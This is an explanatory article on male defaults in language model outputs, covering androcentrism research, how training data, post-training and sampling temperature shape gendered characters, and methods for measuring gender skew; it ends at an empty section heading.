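# Male defaults and the portrayal of women in language model outputs

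## What it means for a language model to default to men

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to write stories, draft teaching cases, look up medical advice and plan careers. Many of these requests mention "a patient", "a worker" or "someone who wants a raise" without saying whether the person is a man or a woman. A male default is a model's tendency to respond to such requests by describing a man, or by giving facts that hold mainly for men, as if men were the ordinary case.

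"Write a one-paragraph case about a patient who comes to the emergency room with chest pain" is an unstated-gender prompt, and in English it is awkward to write a paragraph about someone without a pronoun. The model can write "he", "she" or "they", avoid pronouns, or ask the user for the patient's gender. It then has to list symptoms and perhaps a drug and a dose, and what it presents as typical rests on studies of some group of patients. If the patient is a woman, the model also has to give her an age, a job and somewhere to live.

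ChatGPT has handled characters of unspecified gender in more than one way. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) tested it with four story prompts, ten times each, with the main character described as a man, a woman, a non-binary person or just "a person". Some of the "person" stories used gendered pronouns and a name such as Mark or Sarah. Others avoided gendered pronouns and used a name such as Alex, and these stories were noticeably more generic. ChatGPT also gave the name Alex to six of the 40 characters described as men, so even this apparently neutral name may be slightly associated with men.

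### How a model arrives at "he"

Developers build a language model in stages. They first run enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. The model picks up gender associations at this stage, as a normal part of training. Hafner explains in *Do language models have an issue with gender?* that a model learns from this text how a phrase like "women are" tends to continue. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This shapes the model's manner and hides the most offensive continuations, but Hafner argues that the underlying associations remain.

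When somebody uses the finished model, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw sticks to the favourite. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the only candidates are "he" at 60% and "she" at 40%. At temperature 0.5 the share of "he" rises to 69%. As the temperature approaches zero it rises to 100%, and a modest lean in the probabilities becomes a man every single time. At temperature 2 it falls to 55%. The same model can therefore look mildly or totally skewed depending on a setting that most users never see. (In a real story the name often comes before the pronoun and settles the matter, but the arithmetic for names is the same.)

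### Three defaults that people run together

The most familiar default is making a character a man when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Because this default is a pattern across many stories, a single story about a man is no evidence of it. Researchers have to compare the proportion of women across the stories with a baseline, such as one half or the actual proportion of women in the character's job.

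A model can also default to men without mentioning them, by presenting information that fits men as if it fitted everyone. Car safety is the classic case from engineering. Bailey (2023), in *Women are human too, but not according to the internet*, notes that women in front-end car crashes are 73% more likely than men to suffer serious injury. Safety experts routinely link this gap to the long use of crash-test dummies modelled only on men, although the safety ratings referred to "people". A chatbot can repeat the mistake in grammatically neutral sentences when it lists the symptoms "patients" have or the dose "adults" take. Career advice can repeat it too. Cheryan and Markus (2020), in *Masculine Defaults*, use that term for cases where a culture rewards behaviour associated with the male role, or regards it as standard or necessary. Advice that presents an unbroken run of full-time years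 as the normal route to promotion would fit this description, whoever receives it.

The last default is to assume that a woman in a text is young, urban, Western and without a disability. In *AI's limited understanding of gender puts health equity at risk*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) tested 16 models from the GPT, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families and found that they tie gender closely to biological sex characteristics. The researchers warn that a model which links "woman" rigidly to "uterus" or "estrogen" could misread the needs of women who are past menopause or have had a hysterectomy. Their warning is based on word associations, mostly in models that are now old, rather than on a count of bad advice given to patients. But it shows how a model can take women into account and still overlook a large share of them. Post-training may make this worse. *Reflections and New Directions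 for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that post-training can narrow the range of a model's outputs until whole groups look one-dimensional.

Progress on one of these defaults is little evidence of progress on the others. A developer could make half of all invented patients women and leave the symptom list unchanged, and all of those women could also be thirty and live in a large city.

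### Men as people, women as women

The idea of a male default is much older than language models. *Is Man the Measure of All Things?* (Bailey, LaFrance and Dovidio, 2019) defines androcentrism as the propensity to centre society on men and their needs while marginalising women. Androcentrism also makes men the gender-neutral standard and women the gender-specific case. The paper's examples include the generic "he" and medical research on male participants that doctors then applied to women, which harmed women's health.

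Linguists have a related term, markedness. The plural "books" is marked because it carries an extra ending, and the singular "book" is unmarked. *Marked Personas* (2023) applies the term to social groups, noting that people tend to mention a dominant group without explanation and label everyone else, and that masculinity tends to be the unmarked gender. "We think of generic people as men, and men as generic people," the psychologist April Bailey says in Colgate University's *Language of the Common Man* (2022).

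Psychologists have tested this on individuals using, among other methods, the Implicit Association Test, which times how fast people sort words into paired categories. Bailey and colleagues used it in a 2020 paper to study links between "person" and men. Burkins, Kurdi and Bailey replicated the pattern in *Men as people, women as gendered*, which reports three studies with 1,627 participants. Both men and women tended to associate "person" words with men and gender words with women.

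The habit also appears in how parents talk. *Kids and Girls* (Leshin, Benitez and colleagues, 2025) asked 620 parents, mostly American mothers, to caption playground photographs aloud for their children. The parents used a neutral label such as "kid" 28% of the time for boys and 21% of the time for girls. The gap is real but not large, and it reversed in a second study, which used a picture book, when the characters acted against gender stereotypes. Parents used neutral labels more often for a girl digging for worms than for a boy painting his nails. The default child therefore seems to be a boy who behaves as people expect boys to.

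Language models learn from text, so the most relevant test for them is one on text. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) used word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that record the contexts in which a word occurs. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, and a score called cosine similarity, with a maximum of 1, measures how similar the lists are. "Scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher" and 0.036 with "instead". The embeddings came from more than 630 billion words of web text. Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people ("person", "somebody", "humanity") with 36 words for men and 38 for women, and found that the words for people were more similar to the words for men. The effect was of medium size (d = 0.465, where d is the difference in units of standard deviation), well below the 1.24 that earlier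 work found for the link of science with men and arts with women.

The result held when the researchers removed words like "he" and "man", which English speakers have long used for anybody, so this grammatical convention alone does not explain the association between the two sets of words. Frequency does not explain it either, because words for men did not occur significantly more often than words for women in that corpus.

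Studies of language models show the same pattern. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports that models that judge whether one sentence follows from another lean towards accepting that a "person" is male, but lean neither way on whether a "person" is female. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) reports a subtler version in models that fill in blanks in works of fiction. When "person" replaced "man", the sentence typically counted or ranked, as in "the first person who", whereas when it replaced "woman", the sentence more often sorted her into a type, as in "the sort of person who".

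The association also appears in words unrelated to people. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, scored about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 language models and found that terms with more masculine associations tended to have more abstract meanings. They also tested a suggestion by Bailey and a co-author that people think of men as many things and of women as one, and found that online images for male-typed terms did show a wider range of objects. Both correlations are weak, about 0.17 and 0.1 in size, so they are slight tendencies across the whole vocabulary and a poor guide to any single word.

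### Defaults, stereotypes and errors

A language model defaults to men when it makes a person male although nothing in the text suggests a man. A stereotype links a gender to a particular role or trait, such as women to nursing or men to engineering. Either could lead a model to make an engineer male, so the two can't be distinguished using a test that includes only engineers and surgeons.

Bailey and colleagues found a trace of the difference in their embeddings. Words for women were closer to female-typed traits such as "compassionate" than to male-typed traits such as "brave", while words for men were about equally close to both. Stereotypes alone would have put words for men closer to the male-typed traits. The association for women's words is only just statistically significant for traits, but it is clearer for verbs such as "giggle" and "kill".

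Jobs that people associate with women are a sharper test of the male default, because the stereotype predicts a woman and the default predicts a man. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four models that read both images and text, using pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. Asked to describe what the person was doing, most of the models used neutral wording in nearly every case. When they had to classify the person as male or female, all four called the hairdresser a man 88% to 97% of the time, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. For hairdressers, the male default outweighed the stereotype, which could not be seen from the neutral descriptions.

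*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports a similar split for cooking. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B and N-ATLaS, a model for Nigerian languages, attributed cooking almost entirely to women, but in the stories they wrote, the cook was clearly more often a man.

Stereotypes can also override the gender given in a prompt. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes a model's continuations of a wedding scene that began with "the nurse and his partner". Most kept the nurse male, but a minority made the nurse a woman. In one, she is called Sarah and works double shifts while a man called Marcus reheats her dinner.

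That continuation is a mistake because it contradicts the prompt. Most defaults are not mistakes in this sense. An invented patient has no true sex for the model to get wrong, and a model that makes nearly every patient with severe haemophilia male is matching the epidemiology. But when a model presents facts about men as facts about everyone, even a single sentence about what "adults" need can be false, and a reader can check it against the evidence for women.

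### What harm a default can do

Researchers usually distinguish representational harms, or harms of portrayal, from allocational harms. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines an allocational harm as one that arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. It defines a representational harm as one that arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Teaching cases in which every heart patient is a man cause representational harm, whereas a triage tool causes allocational harm if it gives a woman a later appointment than a man with the same complaint.

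Blodgett and colleagues argue that portrayal is harmful in its own right, whether or not it later affects allocation, because language helps to keep social hierarchies in place. They also found that researchers relied on a link between portrayal and allocation but seldom tested it. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that they surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

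The chest-pain prompt is hard to place in the two-way division. A woman who receives a symptom list drawn from studies of men gets a worse answer than a man would, but she has not lost a job, and nobody has insulted her. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* puts this in a separate category, quality-of-service harm, while Blodgett and colleagues count differences in performance among the representational harms. The separate label seems more useful for medical and career advice, where the main question is whether the answer works for the person who asked.

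### Which women, and which direction

Intersectionality is the idea that gender, race, age, disability and other attributes act together, so studying how a system treats women and how it treats older people separately does not show how it treats older women. The idea comes from Black feminist scholarship, and Blodgett and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 work. It matters for defaults because people assume more than a gender when they imagine an unspecified person. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a research review, reports that people also tend to picture an undefined person as White, and an undefined man or woman as heterosexual.

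A group's other attributes can change which gender people treat as its default. In the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA003*, a survey of more than 5,000 people in over 40 regions, attitudes to Black people and to politicians tracked attitudes to the men in each group more closely than attitudes to the women. Attitudes to White people, however, tracked attitudes to White women more closely than attitudes to White men.

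Defaults may not always run towards men. In *Investigation of gender bias in the mental imagery of faces*, Kunst, Juettemeier and colleagues (2023) predicted a male default in a hypothesis they registered before collecting data. They showed 645 students in China, Ghana, Norway, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States 300 pairs each of blurred variants of one face, and asked which face in each pair looked more like a "typical person". The composite faces made from their choices looked more like women than men, and a second study with 115 Americans gave the same result. The base face was White, which may matter given the survey just described. Kunst and colleagues suggest that the typical person may be male in words while the default face is female.

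The same caution applies to language models. Some tests find more women than men among the characters they invent. Even in the study that included the cooking stories, switching from direct questions to stories raised the share of men in 117 of 176 combinations of model and task, and raised the share of women in the other 59. But on the tasks where stories raised the share of women on average, the increase was small, and the direct answers had been so heavily male that the share of men could hardly rise further.

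## How male defaults get into a model

### What the training text contains

Few developers release their training data, so most of what researchers know about this stage comes from open models such as OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with its training data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled 100,000 documents from OLMo's corpus for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. "Homemaker" had the highest share of words for women, at 85%. Women were also scarcer in the text than in the American workforce, so a model that matched the text exactly would still underrepresent women in most jobs.

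*ROBBIE* (2023) reports that "he" generally outnumbers "she" in popular public datasets. It also cites figures showing that 30% of the data points in the training data for Google's PaLM model contained "he" or "him", while 14% contained a female pronoun.

Word frequency explains only part of the male default. The link that Bailey and colleagues found between "person" words and men comes instead from the contexts in which words appear, which word vectors (also called word embeddings) record.

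### Computing a word's gender from its vector

To score how masculine a word is, researchers draw a line through the space of word vectors from female words to male ones and measure how far the word points along it. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan built their line from five pairs: man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female and boy/girl. They scaled every vector to length 1, subtracted the female vector from the male one in each pair, averaged the five differences and scaled the result to length 1 again:

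$$\mathbf{g} = \frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(\mathbf{m}_k - \mathbf{f}_k)$$

A term's score is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the term's vector, also of length 1. This is the cosine similarity between the term and the line. Positive scores are masculine.

In a toy version, each word has two numbers and the axis comes from a single pair, "he" at (0.6, 0.8) and "she" at (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting "she" from "he" gives (1.2, 0), so the axis is (1, 0). A word at (0.28, 0.96) scores 0.28 and leans male, and a word at (−0.28, 0.96) scores −0.28 and leans female. The second number is the same for both pronouns, so it cancels, and whatever they have in common has no effect on the score.

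The zero point depends on the chosen pairs rather than on the average word, and scores spread more widely in some models than in others. A score of 0.1 in one model therefore can't be compared with 0.1 in another, so researchers usually rank words within each model.

### Men and abstract words

In a study published in November 2026, Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan found the link between masculine and abstract terms mentioned earlier by applying this calculation to 103,428 common English words and phrases. They used 12 models, ranging from older fixed word vectors to BERT, GPT-2 and a commercial embedding model from OpenAI. Nearly all the terms had human ratings of concreteness, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete).

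More masculine terms tended to be less concrete in all 12 models. The correlation between masculinity and concreteness averaged −0.174 and ranged from −0.066 to −0.233. Mean concreteness was 3.42 for the most feminine tenth of terms and 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. Among words for acts of communication, "crying", "singing" and "whisper" were more feminine and concrete, while "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" were more masculine and abstract. Verbs and adverbs tended to be more masculine than nouns for things.

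Much of the result comes from phrases, which had a mean correlation of −0.252, compared with −0.085 for single words. One model showed a small reversal for single words. The frequency, length and part of speech of the words inside the phrases accounted for roughly half of the phrase association.

The pattern also appears in other languages. Using ratings from native speakers and vectors trained on each language, the correlations in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian ranged from −0.11 to −0.27. Correlations from smaller sets of ratings for Turkish, Italian, French, Portuguese and Indonesian were also negative. In Google Images, 67% of the faces were male, and abstract search terms returned a higher share of men. That correlation was −0.22 when terms with no faces were counted as 0% male, but it weakens to −0.07 among terms with at least one face.

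The last test used free associations, the first three words that come to mind for a cue, from people and three language models. Both gave more masculine replies to more abstract cues. The mean correlation between a cue's concreteness and the masculinity of the replies was −0.18 for people, −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral. The method itself may produce part of this correlation. If people answer abstract cues with abstract words, and word vectors place abstract words on the male side, the replies will score as masculine even if nobody was thinking about men.

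The correlation of −0.174 means that a term's gender association accounts for only about 3% of the variation in concreteness (0.174 squared), and comparing the two extreme tenths makes the link look larger than it is for an ordinary word. The study is also correlational, as Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan acknowledge. It includes no invented patients, career advice or users, so it can't show that anyone receives a worse answer because "vindicate" leans male. It is useful here because it shows how far gender associations spread beyond words for people in the material that models learn from.

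### From an association to a "he"

An association in a vector does not necessarily affect what a model writes. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether it does in nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They wrote one-line scenes about "someone" and asked the models for the person's likely gender. When the scene was neutral, such as someone walking down the street, the models answered "female" 14.2% of the time. When it included something people associate with women, such as someone walking past a cosmetics store, they answered "female" 34.8% of the time.

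Across all the concepts, including male-typed ones, being in the scene without taking part (for example, never going into the store) produced 73% of the shift that came from taking part (for example, shopping there). These results came from direct questions rather than stories, but the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word moved in the same way in the four models tested without post-training.

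The direct way to test whether the training text causes such biases is to change the text and train again. In an early attempt described in *Pythia* (2023), researchers swapped gendered pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of the training data. Measured gender bias fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a more targeted experiment on two sizes of OLMo 2. They went back to an early point in training and found documents in the next batch that mentioned jobs on which the model showed a bias. They changed the pronouns in those documents to the gender opposite to the stereotype, then repeated that stretch of training with everything else in the same order. Each test sentence had two workers and one pronoun, as when a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design", and the model had to pick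 the person the pronoun referred to. The accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences shrank in both models, for both male-typed and female-typed jobs.

A causal test therefore supports the claim that pronouns near a job title contribute to a job stereotype, although Nadkarni and colleagues stress that pronouns are not the only cause. Neither experiment tested prompts that mention only "a person", so the claim that training text causes the male default in model output is still an inference.

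The training text can't be the whole explanation for male defaults. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares models trained in two different ways on identical data. Models that learned to fill in blanks used gender-neutral pronouns far more often than models that learned to continue a text. Among the models that learned to continue a text, larger ones used fewer male pronouns.

### Post-training often adds women

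Before post-training, the first OLMo 7B slightly exaggerated the gender skew of its training corpus. In architecture and engineering, women's share of the output was 7 percentage points below their share of the corpus, according to Thaler and colleagues. It was 21 points above in a version fine-tuned on example answers, and 51 points above in a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Construction moved much less, from 7 points below to 5 above and then 10 above, so the jobs kept much of their stereotyped order even as the share of women rose.

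Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar rise in the newer OLMo 3 7B. They asked the model for short life stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender, then used another model to label each character's gender. Compared with the model before post-training, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. At 3.14 times the odds, an occupation with women in 40% of the original stories would have them in about 68%. Carpenters, however, remained overwhelmingly men.

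Before post-training, the first OLMo portrayed too few people as women, whereas OLMo 3 already portrayed women at a higher rate than their share of the American workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked. A male-heavy web evidently doesn't guarantee a male-heavy model, even before post-training.

Why post-training has this effect is unclear. Thaler and colleagues point out that the example answers, at 61% male to 39% female, were less skewed than the corpus, and that preferred answers were more balanced than rejected ones. But data that still leans male doesn't easily explain why a model would over-represent women. Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and found 7.7% more female words than male ones, though mentions of the chosen occupations leaned male. They conclude that neither fact accounts for the shift.

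Neither research team removed a part of post-training and retrained the model, so any claim about which part caused the rise is an inference. The overall rise may also partly reflect a change in prompts, because both teams gave the original model an unfinished text to continue and gave the later versions a question or an instruction. The three later versions of OLMo 3 all got the same prompt, but the margins of error around their figures overlap widely.

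Post-training can also affect tone. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) reports that, in scenarios about conflict, instruction-tuned models often become more punitive in their wording towards men while keeping a therapeutic tone towards women. A higher number of women in a model's output therefore doesn't show that the model treats men and women alike.

When post-training narrows a model's outputs, the narrowing may start with the people who rate answers. Research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that raters tend to favour conventional text even among equally correct options, and a model trained on their choices can learn the same preference. The same paper found that some models instead come out too varied, and *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that the effect of each stage depends on the training recipe. Where narrowing does happen, it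 can increase a lean towards either gender before sampling begins.

### How sampling turns 60% into 90%

With two options, the temperature formula given earlier raises the odds to the power $1/T$. Suppose 60% of the characters in some role are men in the training text, and the model has learned that share exactly. The odds are 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.18 they become $1.5^{5.56}$, or about 9.5 to 1, and 90% of the model's characters are men. If training had already raised the share from 60% to 66%, a temperature of 0.3 would be low enough to reach 90%. At 0.7, the lowest setting that Thaler and colleagues tried, 60% rises only to 64%, which fits their finding that sampling settings made little practical difference.

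*SPAGBias* (2026) describes the effect in a 7B chat model from DeepSeek. Even when the model gave almost identical probabilities to an answer about a man and one about a woman, a temperature near zero widened the gap in favour of the slightly more likely one.

A lower temperature favours the most likely token, however, which may not belong to the more likely gender. If a model gives six men's names 10% each and "Sarah" 40%, men have 60% of the probability, but at a temperature of 0.5 the character is Sarah 73% of the time. OLMo 3 did produce more women at lower temperatures. The amplification can also be mild. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026), the share of female protagonists rose only from 79% to 82% when Qwen2.5 7B always took the most likely token.

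The study mainly examined diffusion language models, which start from a passage of blanks and fill it in over several steps. It tested the sampler's causal effect by changing only the sampler and keeping the model and prompts fixed. One such model, LLaDA, gave a story's manager a 66% probability of being a woman, but with its default sampler only 21% of the stories had a female manager. The sampler drafts a token for every blank and keeps the drafts with the highest probabilities, so it often discards a "she" that was less likely than "he".

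That rule alone should have favored women managers, who were the likelier option. Che and colleagues attribute the shift towards men to the order in which the sampler settles words. It starts with the positions where the model is most confident, and those early words leaned male before any pronoun appeared. On prompts where the model itself was nearly balanced between men and women, the share of men rose from 55% when the sampler settled one token per step to 80% when it settled four, which runs faster.

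### When the evidence itself comes from men

A model's medical answers can also pick up a male default from literature that presents findings from research on men as facts about patients in general.

Bronwyn Graham, who directs a centre for sex and gender equity in medicine at the University of New South Wales, says that medical research neglects women, from cell and animal studies to clinical trials (Haxton, 2026, *'Bikini medicine' has marginalised women in every area of health*). According to Graham, doctors still use treatments from before the 1990s that nobody tested on women, and guidelines for heart disease and depression don't reflect the different forms these conditions take in women. Graham adds that medical students don't know the evidence they learn is biased.

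These statements come from one specialist and include no participation figures, and the remark about older treatments probably isn't true of every drug. Haxton also doesn't discuss language models, so the link between skewed trials and skewed chatbot answers is an inference. It is plausible because a model cannot learn from studies that nobody carried out.

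## How defaults are tested and measured

A language model can look balanced on one test of gender and heavily skewed on another because the tests measure different things. To study how a model treats accountants, for example, researchers can ask it whether accountants are usually men or women, make it choose between a man and a woman, give it two copies of an accountant's file that differ only in gender, or have it write a story about an accountant and note the character's gender.

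### Direct questioning

The easiest test is to ask a model directly which gender goes with a role or trait. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, researchers asked models who most often does a certain job or household task in a given country. They scored the answers on a five-point scale from −2 ("almost always men") to +2 ("almost always women"), with 0 for "equally". They also asked people the same question so they could compare the models' answers with local opinion on the same scale.

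Other direct questions ask whether the model agrees with a stereotype. *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) presented 12 models with statements such as "Women are emotional", and the models seldom agreed.

Such a result shows only that a model rejects the statement when somebody puts it bluntly. Developers can train a model to do this without changing which roles it gives women and men in its stories. An answer that names a gender is not necessarily biased, since most American hairdressers, for example, are women.

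### Forced choice and the option to decline

In a forced-choice test, researchers fix the possible answers in advance. The simplest version measures the probabilities the model assigns to those answers, without having it write one. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) gave models an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and added up the probabilities of 11 male words, such as "he" and "his", and of 11 female ones. They scaled the two totals to add up to 1. Because of this scaling, a model can appear to lean strongly towards one gender even if it would almost never write any of the 22 words at that point. The test also requires access to the probabilities, which Lum and colleagues could not get for GPT-4.

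Raw probabilities are hard to interpret without a control. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) measured how likely models were to continue phrases such as "The person who has testosterone is" with "a man", "a woman" or "nonbinary". As a control, they also measured how likely the models were to continue the phrases with 47 nouns that don't refer to people. Some models gave these nouns higher probabilities than words for transgender and non-binary people, which suggests that these models had learned little about how the words for transgender and non-binary people are used.

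Researchers can give a chatbot a list of options, but a model with no preference still has to pick one. The order of the options can affect its choice, so Pikuliak's software can shuffle them between repeats.

Adding an answer option such as "undetermined" lets the model abstain, or decline to guess. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), includes such an option. In one scenario, a boy and a girl stay behind to talk to a teacher, and the model has to say who was good at maths. Nothing in the text shows who was, so the correct answer is "undetermined".

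This format shows whether a model guesses when the evidence is clearly missing. It shows less about what happens when the gap goes unnoticed. A model that abstains 98 times out of 100 and picks the boy the other two times scores well, even though all its guesses were male. Results also depend heavily on the wording. In Pikuliak's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.01 on the BBQ items, on a scale from 0 (least biased) to 1 (most biased). It scored 0.69 when asked whether men or women would be more likely to say things like "I am emotional", even though it could answer "neither".

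### Gender swap tests

A gender swap test gives a model two copies of a text that differ only in the person's gender, so a consistent difference in the outputs must come from the gender. Researchers can swap the gender of a tenant applying for a flat, a patient in an exam question or the two partners in a quarrel about laundry. If they swap names instead of words like "man" and "woman", the names may also suggest a race, an age or a social class, which can interact with gender.

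The test cannot detect a mistake that both copies share. A model that gives men and women the same list of heart attack symptoms passes, even if the list comes from studies of men. To catch this, researchers need to check the list against medical evidence on women. A third copy that leaves out the gender shows whether the answer for "a patient" is closer to the answer for a man or for a woman.

When the outputs are lists, a common way to compare them is Jaccard overlap, the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number of different items in the two lists together:

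$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of ten symptoms share seven, they contain 13 different symptoms in total, so their overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. The measure ignores order, and it treats "tiredness" and "fatigue" as different symptoms unless the researchers merge synonyms first.

A model chooses its words partly at random, so its lists differ even when the prompt stays the same. A swap test therefore needs repeat runs with the gender unchanged. Suppose the lists for a man and a woman overlap by 0.70 on average. Without repeats, the 0.30 shortfall from a perfect match could be mistaken for the effect of gender. If two runs of the man's prompt overlap by only 0.75, then 0.25 of that shortfall arises without any change of gender, and gender might explain the remaining 0.05. The woman's prompt needs a repeat as well. If her lists overlap with each other by only 0.65, the average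 for same-gender pairs is also 0.70, and the overlap gives no sign of a gender effect.

### Open generation and reading gender from a text

In open generation tests, researchers have the model write something and record the gender it gives the characters. *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives* (2025) describes a simple version in which researchers ask for the opening and setting of a story about a character in some occupation. They repeat the same prompt many times and look at the names and pronouns. The prompt doesn't reveal that the test is about gender, so it doesn't cue the model to avoid bias.

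To get closer to what people use chatbots for, Lum and colleagues asked for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, user personas (sketches of imaginary customers that designers work from) and short paragraphs for people learning English. These prompts are more like ordinary requests than a riddle about a boy and a girl is, but the researchers did not check them against real conversations.

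After collecting the texts, researchers have to decide each character's gender. Lum and colleagues counted pronouns. They classed a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and otherwise as female. They dropped texts without gendered pronouns. The rule is quick and easy to repeat, but it can misclassify a text. For example, a story about a wowho quarrels with her father and two brothers may contain more "he" than "she". When there are no pronouns, a character's name can help, unless it is used for both men and women, as Alex is.

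How a study counts characters without a clear gender can change its result. If 60 of 100 stories are about men, 20 are about women and 20 never reveal the gender, men make up 60% of all the stories but 75% of those that reveal a gender. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns* scored a man as −2, a woman as +2 and everything else, including refusals and stories without a single main character, as 0. On that scale, the 100 stories would average −0.8, or −1.0 without the unclear ones. The study kept unclear cases in because dropping them would exaggerate the male lean of models that often leave gender open, and it repeated the analysis without them as a check.

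Researchers can't tell from open generation why a model produced a male character, or from a count of men and women how the story portrays them.

### Using a second model as judge

Labeling tens of thousands of stories by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model to do it. That model can also be biased, and might, for instance, label an engineer as a man when the story uses no pronoun for the character. Researchers usually check its labels against those of people who have labeled a sample of the texts independently of each other.

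*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, first to decide whether a script had a single main character and then to identify that character's gender. Two people labelled a sample of the scripts, and when both had assigned a gender, the judge agreed with them 97% of the time. Even if the remaining 3% were all women whom the judge had mistaken for men, the average score would move by only 0.12 on the scale from −2 to +2. However, the 97% figure excludes scripts that the people found unclear, where a judge's assumptions matter most.

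GPT-4o-mini also scored the answers to direct questions. The researchers rescored these answers with two other models and then with a fixed search for key phrases. The main result kept the same direction and statistical significance each time.

Pikuliak avoids the problem by not using a model as judge, citing concerns about bias and reproducibility. GenderBench relies on simple rules instead, and many of its prompts restrict the model to answering "yes", "no" or a letter.

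### From a count to a gap

If $m$ of $n$ stories feature a man, the male share is $\hat{p} = m/n$. The stories are a sample of what the model could have written, so the share comes with a margin of error, which at the usual 95% level is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Suppose 70 of 100 stories about an accountant feature a man. The male share, $\hat{p}$, is 70%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The gap from the baseline is $\hat{p} - b$, where $b$ is the share of men that the researchers have chosen for comparison. If 40% of accountants are men but local people believe that 60% are, the gap is 30 points from the actual share and 10 points from the believed share.

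| Baseline | Share of men in baseline | Gap in points | Range with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +20 | +11 to +29 |
| Workforce | 40% | +30 | +21 to +39 |
| Local opinion | 60% | +10 | +1 to +19 |

The stories are the same in every row, yet one researcher could report a gap three times as large as another's. Measurement can't determine which distribution a model should produce. The gap from local opinion is also the least certain, because a survey has a margin of error too. If that margin were also 9 points, the combined margin would be about 13, and a gap of 10 could be due to chance.

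The baselines used to judge a model can undercount women. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns*, researchers recruited 695 adults through Facebook advertisements and surveyed them about 12 occupations and 10 household tasks. Only 30 were American, but their answers about occupations closely matched official US workforce statistics, with a correlation of 0.95. In India the correlation was 0.42, rising to 0.89 for five formal jobs such as doctor and secretary. Most of the mismatch came from informal work, where official surveys undercount women. A model that tends to portray informal workers as men would therefore look more accurate against the official figures than it is.

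The same paper compares its models with film and television, where about three-quarters of characters are men. A model that matched that proportion would have a gap of +25 points from equal shares.

Many tests cover dozens of occupations, so researchers have to combine the results. Lum and colleagues used three measures. If $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ are the shares of men and women for occupation $o$, and there are $O$ occupations, then

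$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p_o^m - p_o^f), \qquad \text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o |p_o^m - p_o^f|$$

The neutrality score is 0 for a perfectly balanced model and rises with imbalance in either direction, so a higher score means a less neutral model. The last measure, stereotype, is the share of the expected gender minus the share of the less expected one, averaged in the same way.

If a model portrays 90% of engineers and 10% of nurses as men, its skew is 0 and its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8. If another model portrays 70% of each group as men, its skew is 0.4, its neutrality score is 0.4 and its stereotype score is 0. Only the second model leans male overall, but a researcher who reported only neutrality would call it less biased because its score is lower.

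### Do short tests predict what models write?

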